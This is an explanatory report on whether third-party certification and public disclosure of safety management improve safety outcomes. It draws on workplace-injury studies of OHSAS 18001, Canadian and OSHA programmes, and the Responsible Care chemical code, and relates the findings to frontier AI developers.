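# Third-party certification and public disclosure of AI developers' safety management practices

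## What is certified, and what is disclosed?

Third-party certification and public disclosure are two ways of pushing firms towards safety without telling them which technology to use. In certification, an outside body audits how a firm manages some risk and states in writing that the firm meets a standard. In disclosure, a firm publishes information about its safety, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. One or both have applied to factories, chemical plants, mines, hospitals and polluters for decades, and researchers have measured how injuries, accidents and emissions changed. Both are newer to AI developers, several of which hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Lawmakers have begun to write disclosure duties for the largest developers.

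The AI companies discussed here are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, but each law sets its own threshold. A frontier developer may publish a *safety framework*, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and explains what it does when a model has them. For example, the developer might promise tighter security once a model can help an amateur make a pathogen.

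Brundage and colleagues sort the possible harms into four kinds: people misusing a system, for instance in a cyberattack; the system failing or pursuing the wrong goal; theft of the model or of users' data; and social damage, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Some of these harms can happen before any customer sees a product. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use very capable models inside the company, where outsiders see little.

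### Processes and outcomes

A *process requirement* is a rule about what a firm must do or write down, such as checking the pressure valves every month, keeping a log, or training new staff before they go near the reactor. A *safety outcome* is what then happens, such as burns, leaks or deaths. A leak can happen at a firm that follows every process requirement, and may not happen for years at a careless one.

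The certificates discussed here concern processes. A *management system standard* sets out how an organisation must plan, run, check and improve its handling of a risk, but not what result it must reach. The best-known are ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 45001 for health and safety at work, all published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO also publishes a rulebook for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015). Under the rulebook, a certificate demonstrates that a management system meets the standard, works in practice and "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives", which the firm sets itself. The rulebook makes the certified firm, not the certifier, responsible for the results, and states that an audit relies on samples and so cannot guarantee full conformity.

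Auditors pay some attention to outcomes. They check whether the firm measures its performance against its targets, and they treat a fault as serious when it puts the intended results in doubt. But a firm with poor results can pass if it has a convincing plan to improve them.

Disclosure can concern processes or outcomes. A company that publishes its safety policy discloses a process, while one that publishes the number of injuries at each of its plants practises *outcome disclosure*. The categories can be confused because a law that compels publication is itself a rule about what firms must do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) therefore classifies nutrition labels as "process regulation", which it contrasts with "substantive" limits on what developers may do with their systems. In studying what makes firms safer, the content of the publication matters more than the legal form.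 Charnock and colleagues, for example, group the information that developers should disclose about internal models under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Those headings describe the hazard and the controls on it, but not the outcomes, much as a chemical plant might report how much chlorine it stores and how it guards the tank without reporting how often chlorine escaped.

### Who checks whom

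Several kinds of checking go by similar names.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside auditor (firms also audit themselves) | Practices, records or claims, against requirements fixed beforehand | Findings |
| Certification | A certification body, or certifier | The findings of its audit | A certificate or a refusal |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, often a national one | The certifier | Recognition that the certifier is competent |
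| Model evaluation | The developer's own staff or an outside evaluator | What an AI model does under test | Measurements of abilities and behaviour |
| Government inspection | A public official | A site or product, against the law | Orders, penalties or a clean report |

In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, a third party is independent of whoever provides the thing being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. Even an outside consultant counts as the first party when running a firm's internal audit under the firm's control. A customer checking a supplier is a second party, and so is a regulator acting for consumers. An assessor's category depends on control and interest rather than payment, since firms pay third-party certifiers too.

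ISO writes standards but leaves certification to private certifiers. Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO cautions that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. In an example given by Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026 to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The accreditation body examined the certifier, which in turn examines companies, so the accreditation body does not have to judge any particular AI developer.

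Model evaluation is a separate activity in which researchers put questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. An evaluator may establish that a model refuses to help with a bioweapon without learning whether the company could stop a thief from copying the model. A security audit might cover the risk of theft but not how the model responds to dangerous requests. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether evaluation results hold outside the test settings.

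### One certification cycle

Suppose a chemical company wants its safety management certified. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from the accreditation body IAS, explains the procedure clause by clause.

The company first states the scope it wants, which is the set of sites and activities the certificate will cover. A site outside the scope is not audited, so the scope is the first thing to check for anyone relying on the certificate. The company must also disclose whether a consultant helped set up its management system and, if so, name the consultant. The certifier then decides whether it is competent to do the audit, and sets the audit's scope and criteria after talking to the company.

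Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors read the company's procedures, check that it plans and carries out internal audits, and judge whether it is ready for Stage 2. Stage 2 takes place on site, where the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They always work from a sample, interviewing staff, watching work in progress and pulling records. The company agrees the dates in advance, can object to a particular auditor, and usually supplies a guide for each one. Certifiers can also visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint, but only under conditions they have announced beforehand.

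When practice falls short of a requirement, the auditors record a *nonconformity*. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it does not, though several minor nonconformities on the same point can together count as a major one. Auditors must not suggest causes or solutions, so the company has to identify the cause and propose corrective action itself. If the certifier cannot verify within six months of the end of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been corrected, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to correct it is enough, so a company can receive a certificate while it still has minor nonconformities that it and the certifier know about.

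People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate, which runs for three years. Auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and carry out a renewal audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. If the company stops meeting the requirements or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months, and withdraws it or narrows its scope if the problem persists. The public can find out whether a certificate is valid but generally cannot read the audit report, because the certifier owes the company confidentiality.

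Nor is any of this a legal inspection: the slides note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

The company seeking certification pays for the whole process. ISO's rules describe this as a "potential threat to impartiality" and separate roles to limit it. Accreditation bodies check that separation. For example, the Philippine Accreditation Bureau's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) includes questions on whether the certifier sells consultancy or internal audits to the firms it certifies, whether former consultants wait two years before auditing a firm they advised, and whether the certifier has examined its own sources of income. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the certifier is still paid by the company it assesses.

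Yearly audits suit chemical plants better than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models and the software around them can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They would keep periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and add continuous monitoring for the rest.

### How either could make a firm safer

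Much of the benefit of certification may come from preparing for it. A company that never investigated its small accidents has to start investigating them to pass, and it may learn from them. This benefit is lost if staff write the procedure for the auditor's visit and then carry on as before.

Auditors may also find faults that insiders have stopped noticing. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to do this, partly because outsiders are less prone to groupthink and partly because a company rushing to release a model has reasons to judge its own precautions leniently. But an auditor can miss a fault by checking only samples, or play it down in the hope of being rehired.

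If large customers insist on certified suppliers, good safety management earns money. Brundage and colleagues think audited AI developers could win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries; without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. How well this works depends on how closely buyers examine the certificates. A purchasing department that only needs a certificate on file will accept the easiest one to get, and its suppliers will look for the most lenient certifier. Fear of losing the certificate could keep a firm careful between audits, but only if certifiers actually withdraw certificates and the loss would hurt the firm.

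Disclosure works through the people who read and act on it. If a hospital has to publish its infection rate, the figure must reach someone who can use it, such as a patient choosing where to have an operation, an insurer, a regulator, or the hospital's own director, who may never have seen it next to the neighbouring hospital's. That person has to act on it, and the hospital has to respond by preventing infections. Any of these steps can fail. People may not read the figure, or may be unable to tell whether a high rate reflects poor hygiene or sicker patients. A patient in an ambulance can't choose a hospital. The hospital may also find it easier to lower the figure by testing less or turning away the frailest patients than to prevent infections.

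Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in AI developers, since many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. That objection seems stronger for descriptions of safeguards, which could help someone get around them, than for counts of incidents. But a count also needs interpretation, since it depends partly on how hard the company looked for incidents.

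### Selection and treatment effects

Suppose certified plants turn out to have fewer injuries than uncertified ones. This could mean that certification made them safer, or that safer plants are the ones that apply. The *selection effect* is the part of the gap that existed before certification; the *treatment effect* is the part of the change in safety that certification caused. Here is an invented example, in injuries per 100 workers a year:

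| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Uncertified plants | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Of the final gap of 1.8, 1.0 was there at the start and is due to selection. The remaining 0.8 is the treatment effect, a 20% fall from the certified plants' starting rate of 4.0. A researcher who saw only the final rates could correctly report that certified plants have 36% fewer injuries, but couldn't separate the two effects. The 0.8 figure assumes that certified plants would have stayed at 4.0 without the certificate, which nobody can observe. Studies differ mostly in how they estimate what that rate would have been.

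*Matching* compares each certified plant with an uncertified one that is similar in industry, size, past injuries and whatever else the researcher has data on. It can't account for traits missing from the data. The most troublesome of these is whether managers care about safety, because managers who do may both seek certificates and prevent injuries.

*Difference-in-differences* compares changes instead of levels. The calculation for the table is (3.2 − 4.0) − (5.0 − 5.0) = −0.8. If injuries at the uncertified plants had also fallen, from 5.0 to 4.5, the estimate would shrink to −0.3, because 0.5 of the improvement would have occurred in both groups. Fixed differences between the groups, including caring managers, don't affect the estimate as long as their influence on injuries stays constant. The method assumes that injuries in both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification.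 This assumption can easily fail. If plants apply after an unusually bad year, their injuries will probably come down anyway, and the estimate will wrongly count that decline as an effect of certification.

*Random assignment* avoids the problem by letting chance decide which plants get the treatment. With enough plants, caring managers and bad years should be spread about evenly across both groups, so a later difference is most likely due to the treatment. Certification as a whole is hard to assign randomly because firms choose for themselves whether to seek a voluntary certificate. It is easier to randomize parts of the process, such as which plants an inspector visits or how an auditor is paid.

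Even a lottery does not correct for a bad measure, though. A newly certified plant may start writing down cuts and sprains that nobody wrote down before, so its recorded injury rate rises even as the plant gets safer.

These methods also need large samples, and there are few frontier developers. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM all hold the AI certificate, which leaves hardly any uncertified developers to compare them with. For now, measurements of certification's effects have to come from industries with thousands of sites and long accident records.

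## Do certified safety management systems reduce accidents?

Most research on this question concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. It required workplaces to identify their hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well the controls worked. ISO 45001 succeeded it in 2018. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports 56,251 certificates worldwide in 2009 and names Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors among the companies that ask suppliers for a certified safety system.

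### Before and after certification

The strongest American study, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Certifiers supplied the certification records, but the injury data came from a survey that the bureau sends to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year and that private employers are legally required to answer.

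Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on occupational health and safety, described an earlier version of the study in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. He said ten certifiers had given the researchers the names, addresses and certification dates of just over 1,300 American workplaces. The analysis covered only about 300 of them, according to *Prioritizing people*, BSI's promotional report on the same research. Presumably the survey had not reached the others at the right times.

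The researchers first found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. In the version Cottam described, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of certification within the next two years. Each additional case serious enough to cause lost working time was associated with 36% lower odds.

They then paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. After certification, injury and illness cases fell by 20% relative to the uncertified group. Cases that put a worker on restricted duties or in a different job fell by 24%. The earlier version's estimate for the most severe injuries also suggested a reduction, but it was imprecise.

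This design can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Suppose a new manager takes over a factory, replaces the worn machine guards, starts weekly safety meetings and applies for OHSAS 18001 to impress headquarters, and injuries then fall. The uncertified factory in the pair had the same injury record but got no new manager, so the effects of everything the manager did are attributed to the certificate.

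Matching can also create an apparent effect by itself. Suppose a certified plant has a long-run rate of 4 injuries per 100 workers. Its uncertified match has a long-run rate of 5, but happened to record 4 in the year the researchers used to pair them. The next year, the match returns to 5 and the certified plant stays at 4. The certified plant now looks 20% better, although neither plant's long-run rate has changed. This can happen when certified workplaces are safer to begin with, as they were here, because an equally good record at an uncertified workplace is more likely to be luck. Using several years of earlier injury data reduces the problem, and Toffel says in BSI's report that his team looked several years back.

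The certifier Bureau Veritas had fewer reservations about the Harvard research, writing in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) that it "eliminates all doubt". In 2024, a larger Danish study found no effect after certification.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted a certified safety management system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, using 2010–2018 accident reports from a national insurance register. The risk of a severe accident at the adopting workplaces was already 14% lower than at the matched workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no relative fall in reportable accidents overall. The margins of error on the two severe-accident figures run from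 about 2% to 25%, so the study could have missed a modest further improvement.

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply for certification, or workplaces may become safer while they prepare for the audit. If most of the improvement happens during preparation, a study that measures only from the day of certification will miss most of the benefit. The Danish data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a workplace that was always safe and one that improved three years before certification look the same two years before it.

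Both studies concern the old standard. Its replacement, ISO 45001, gives workers a larger part in identifying hazards and requires more of senior managers. Cottam thought in 2022 that these changes might make it more effective, but called this speculation and expected researchers to need several more years of data to find out.

### Dangerous industries and complicated factories

In Spain, safety certificates were more common in sectors where work was more dangerous. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used data from a government survey of managers at 5,147 firms, who were interviewed about accidents over the previous two years. Across 51 sectors, the share of certified firms rose with the rate of minor accidents (a correlation of 0.63) and of serious ones (0.62). In construction, 45% of firms held a certificate, compared with 29%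 in public administration and education.

This is compatible with the American selection effect, although it looks like the reverse. Construction companies have more reason than accountancy firms to want a safety certificate, and the more careful construction companies may be the first to get one. If so, a buyer choosing between two builders can learn something from the certificate, even though many certified firms are dangerous workplaces.

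The Spanish results varied by industry. In construction, certified firms reported 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while uncertified firms reported 186. In most other sectors the difference was not statistically significant. The certified construction firms were also larger, and large firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. In a single model, certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents and 0.3% of the variation in serious ones. Certified firms had more fatal accidents per employee, but fatalities were so rare that a few firms could have produced the difference.

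The survey measured each firm only once, so it cannot show whether any firm improved. It also classed 37% of the firms as certified, in a sample representing 1.1 million Spanish companies. Even though the survey deliberately oversampled large firms, that share is hard to reconcile with a worldwide total of 56,251 certificates. Some managers may have claimed a certificate when they only had a safety system, which would make any real difference between certified and uncertified firms harder to detect.

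Most earlier studies were much smaller. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review studies that found accidents fell among 149 Spanish firms and 37 Croatian ones, and others that found no effect in four Colombian companies or in a comparison of six Iranian ones.

Lo and colleagues studied which kinds of factory benefit most from certification. They followed 211 publicly listed American manufacturers and looked for changes in performance beyond what each firm could have expected without the certificate. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved. The gains were larger at firms whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled process, the steps must follow a fixed order with little slack, so a fault at one step quickly reaches the next.

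Theories of accidents disagree about whether certified safety management systems should reduce them. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. On his theory, stricter rules may not help, because dangerous situations are often ones that no rule anticipated. High reliability theorists reply that organisations can prevent accidents if they treat safety as a priority and pay constant attention to their processes. Lo and colleagues combine the two views, arguing that complexity and coupling increase the harm when people lose control of a process, so a system that improves control helps more where both are high. Organisations also drift away from good habits over time, and regular visits from an outside assessor make this less likely.

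The measures behind this result are rough. The study used research spending and dependence on labour as proxies for complexity, and inventory levels and volatility as proxies for coupling. But a company can spend heavily on research and still run a simple factory. Listed companies also own many sites, and only some of them may be certified. Cottam notes this weakness in several studies that preceded the one by Viswanathan and colleagues.

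### Three Canadian programmes

Canadian provinces reward employers for good safety management, and researchers have evaluated three of these schemes by matching participating firms with similar non-participants and comparing how the two groups changed. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) studied an Alberta certificate that can earn a firm up to 20% off its workers' compensation premiums if its claim costs are below target. Macpherson and colleagues studied the equivalent certificate in Ontario. The newest evaluation, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), studied an Ontario scheme that pays firms as they progress and does not require them to finish.

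| Programme | Firms and period | Change in lost-time injuries | No clear reduction in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta certificate | Certified and matched firms, 2001–2015 | 14% lower | Small firms, oil and gas, forestry |
| Ontario certificate | 346 certified and 310 matched firms, 2009–2020 | 28% lower | Small firms, firms outside construction |
| Ontario incentive scheme | 1,680 participants and matched firms, 48 months | Limited overall; 19% lower in manufacturing without COVID-19 claims | Small firms, healthcare, construction |

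A *lost-time injury* keeps the worker at home after the day of the accident. An employer can reduce the number of these without preventing any accidents, for example by giving a warehouse worker with a broken wrist a desk job for six weeks. Alberta also counted disabling injuries, which include those where the worker stayed on with modified duties, and certified firms did only 3% better by this broader measure. McLeod and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent gain came from return-to-work programmes. In Ontario too, injuries without lost working time did not fall at certified firms relative to uncertified ones, although Macpherson and colleagues found a 20% reduction in "high-impact" injuries. The American result is harder to explain this way, because cases of restricted duties fell by 24%, and they would have risen if employers had merely moved injured people to lighter work.

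The results by industry contradict each other. One Ontario programme worked only in construction, while the other showed no benefit there. Both findings may be right, because the schemes differ in design, but researchers who divide a sample into many groups will also find some differences by chance. The lack of benefit in small firms is more believable because all three evaluations found it. In Alberta, audit scores clustered near 100%, mainly because of small employers, which makes them little use for judging how careful a firm is.

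Among Alberta's certified firms as a whole, those with lower audit scores had higher injury rates, so the scores reflected real differences in safety. McLeod and colleagues are confident that they identified firms with lower risk, but much less sure that certification lowered it, because the firms that became certified may already have been changing their safety practices.

### Quality and environmental standards

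Certification to a standard that is not about safety may also prevent some injuries. ISO 9001 requires a company to document its work processes and correct recurring faults, and a badly organised production line can injure workers as well as spoil products. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001 with non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adoption could have reduced minor injuries but not expensive ones, though the effect is so small that it may be noise.

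*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower rate of occupational injuries, so a doubling would be associated with a fall of about 3%. Because the data are national totals, we can't tell from them whether the certified firms were the ones that became safer. The association was stronger in countries with weak legal protection for workers, which is plausible because a voluntary standard can add more where the law requires little. If the same holds for safety standards, this could help explain why the Danish study found so little.

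For ISO 14001, the environmental standard, the relevant outcome is pollution, and much of the research examines which companies seek certification. In a review of this work, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) among the studies concluding that pressure from regulators and the public can push the worst performers towards certification. Among 3,152 car-industry suppliers in North America, those that had to report toxic releases were more likely to be certified. In a similar European scheme, the intensity of adoption was six times as high in the industries with the worst environmental records. Heavy polluters may apply because they intend to clean up or because a certificate deflects criticism, and the pattern of applications is the same in both cases.

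### Symbolic adoption

A firm adopts a standard *symbolically* when it changes its paperwork but not its working practices. For example, a factory might write a rule that nobody may clear a jammed machine before switching it off, train everyone on the rule, collect their signatures and show the file to the auditor. If night-shift workers still reach into the running machine because stopping the line costs them their bonus, they face the same danger as before.

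Firms have a motive to get certified without changing their safety practices if customers reward the certificate and nobody checks injuries. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a survey of 136 businesses in five European countries in which a better corporate image was among the top reasons for adopting a certified safety system. They suspect that adoption is mostly symbolic in many organisations, and that this explains the weak link between certificates and accidents in Spain. But they infer this from the weak link and did not observe what firms did. Poor data or a badly designed standard could also explain the link's weakness.

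Danish researchers Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, surveyed 4,202 workplaces about their systematic safety procedures and the specific preventive activities those procedures should lead to. On average, certified workplaces did more of both. A small group of certified workplaces had many procedures but did little prevention, which the researchers read as a possible sign of window dressing.

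This suggests that only a minority of certified workplaces, at least in Denmark, treat certification as purely symbolic. The true share could be larger, because the survey relied on self-reports, and a workplace that keeps up appearances for its auditor may do the same in a questionnaire. The results of Lo and colleagues also count against the view that certificates only impress customers. If that were so, sales should have risen while safety and productivity stayed the same.

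A safety management system can be more than a sham and still work poorly. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. These are physical changes, such as a guard that stops the blade when someone opens it. A management system can lead a firm to install the guard, or just to put up a warning sign and record the hazard as controlled. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, concludes that the standard succeeds only under certain combinations of internal conditions and ways of applying it, so the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect at any one firm.

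### Compared with a government inspection

Inspections are a useful comparison because researchers can measure their effect without relying on volunteers. From 1999, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose many of the workplaces it inspected by their injury rates. In one round, OSHA gave priority to workplaces where more than 15 workers per 100 had suffered an injury or illness that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer. A factory with a rate of 15.1 is hardly more dangerous than one with 14.9, but it was much more likely to be inspected.

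Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just on either side of such cutoffs, a method known as *regression discontinuity*. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Any sudden difference in later injuries at the same point should come from those extra inspections, so the effect of one inspection is

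effect = (jump in the injury rate) ÷ (jump in the share inspected).

Li and Singleton estimated that there were about 1.8 fewer cases per 100 workers, a fall of 20%, in the calendar year after the inspection cycle. The injury rate dropped by about 0.4 at the cutoff, and 0.4 ÷ 0.227 is about 1.8. They found no effect in later years or on other measures of injury. The benefit was clearest in manufacturing and less evident in health services.

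Other estimates are lower. Li and Singleton describe a Californian experiment by Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) that compared 409 workplaces in high-risk industries, some of them randomly chosen for inspection. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. A consulting firm that applied the cutoff method to one year of data found no significant effect, and neither did Li and Singleton when they restricted their sample to that year.

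In percentage terms, the 20% fall in all cases that Viswanathan and colleagues attribute to certification equals the higher estimate for an inspection and is about twice the experimental estimate. But inspections probably prevent more injuries per workplace, because OSHA sends inspectors to the dangerous ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reports that workplaces on the priority list averaged 12.8 of these serious cases per 100 workers, against 2.3 for all private workplaces. Li and Singleton's 20% corresponds to 1.8 cases per 100 workers. At an average workplace, a 20% fall would be less than 0.5 cases per 100 workers, and certified American workplaces tend to be safer than comparable ones.

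The gain from certification may last longer than the gain from inspections, since auditors return every year and the effect of inspections that Li and Singleton found was gone after one year. But the evidence for inspections is firmer, because workplaces were selected for inspection by a cutoff or a lottery, neither of which depends on whether managers care about safety. OSHA inspectors also arrive unannounced, at workplaces that might never have applied for a certificate.

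Inspectors sometimes examine the management system too. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) sorted violations at American mines from 2003 to 2010 by the part of a safety management system that had failed, such as planning or the correction of known faults. More enforcement predicted fewer injuries, with a drop ranging from almost nothing to 18% depending on the type of enforcement. The kind of violation that inspectors pursued seemed to matter more than the number of citations or the size of the fines.

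### Which accidents the studies count

Nearly all these results concern frequent injuries. American employers must record a work injury if it causes death, time off, restricted duties or a job transfer, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. A strained back and a severed hand each count as one case. Because these injuries are frequent, even a few hundred workplaces record enough of them for researchers to detect a 20% change.

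Employers' injury records are incomplete. Johnson and colleagues note that employers report amputations and other obvious injuries quite accurately but often leave out hearing loss and repetitive strain, and that small firms report less. Certification can lead a firm to record more of its injuries, but a firm that wants to protect its certificate could also discourage workers from reporting them.

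The samples are far too small to show whether certification prevents rare disasters. Suppose an uncertified chemical plant explodes once in 1,000 years on average. Without certification, 300 plants would be expected to have 1.5 explosions over five years. If certification cut the risk by a fifth, they would be expected to have 1.2, and no study could detect that difference. Even with 3,000 plants, the expected numbers would be 15 and 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 20% estimate therefore can't be assumed to apply to explosions, particularly since a low injury rate can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

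## Do industry safety codes work without outside checks?

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Members ratified it in October 1989, and companies had to adopt it to stay in the association.

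King and Lenox describe the design in the 1990s in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Six codes set out over 100 management practices, covering emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and dealings with suppliers and customers. Nearly all were process requirements. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so each firm set its own targets and could in principle comply by using less office paper.

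Each year, every firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

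### Free riding and adverse selection

A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a cleaner process costs a firm $1 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, spread evenly over 100 firms. The industry gains a net $4 million, but the firm that paid gets back only $50,000. It would do better to skip the investment and benefit from everyone else's, which is known as *free riding*. A large firm that received 30% of the benefit would get back $1.5 million, so it would invest regardless of what the others did. This is one reason to expect large, well-known companies to lead such schemes.

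*Adverse selection* is the risk that an association will attract poor performers. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a poor performer can gain more from joining than a good one. It gets a respectable label and, after an accident, can argue in court that it followed accepted practice. An association that can't identify or exclude such firms may end up with many of them.

Defenders of voluntary codes think they can work without formal penalties. A chief executive whose company lags behind may be embarrassed in front of peers, and engineers who meet at their industry association's workshops can learn techniques that cut waste and save money. Managers may also come to see the neighbours' safety as part of their job.

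Responsible Care seems to have helped the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank after the code was introduced. But an association can protect its members' reputation without reducing their pollution.

### Members' pollution

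King and Lenox tested the code using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

The 130 member firms in 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than similar firms and tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits adverse selection, although members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

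They measured improvement with two statistical models. One, a generalised least squares (GLS) model, compared members with non-members after adjusting for size, sector, visibility and existing pollution. Members' relative emissions improved more slowly, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

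The fixed-effects model gave every firm its own baseline, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms, such as an unusually dirty product. Its estimate of the code's effect therefore depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The estimate was again negative, at −0.070, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence that members improved more slowly is therefore weak, and there was no sign in either model that they improved faster.

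Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. Non-members accounted for the faster decline, since members improved about as fast as before the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. A comparison of two periods can't separate this effect from other changes affecting chemical companies after 1990.

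King and Lenox also had to estimate plant sizes before 1996, because they had employee numbers only for that year. They relied partly on a "production ratio" that plants reported each year, which is that year's output divided by the previous year's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that this ratio is close to useless because plants calculated it inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors can hide a real effect, which makes the fixed-effects result harder to interpret.

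Gamper-Rabindran and Finger collected yearly employee numbers for 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. In their raw figures, Responsible Care appears successful, because toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants.

However, members' plants were larger to begin with, emitted more per employee and belonged to more polluting branches of the industry. High-emitting plants may have cheap ways to cut emissions that cleaner plants have already used. Clean Air Act rules also required plants with large emissions of certain hazardous pollutants to install controls as good as those at the best plants, whether or not their owners had signed a code. Either factor could have caused a steep decline in emissions without Responsible Care.

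The researchers therefore looked for *instrumental variables*, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code costs the company less because it already has to do some of what the code requires. Membership then also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. Researchers can estimate the code's effect by comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants whose owners had no such push to join.

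The method fails if Dow applies lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. But that would make the code look more effective than it was, because it would be credited with improvements it didn't cause.

In the working paper, the code made no clear difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase, and the code produced a statistically significant reduction at only about 1% of participating plants. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% and its pollution intensity by an estimated 15.1%. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year at the time.

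The final estimate for intensity lies outside the working paper's range, so the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the sample and method, and it would be rash to rely on the 15.9%. But King and Lenox's models and both versions of the later study show no evidence of a benefit, even though they handle selection differently.

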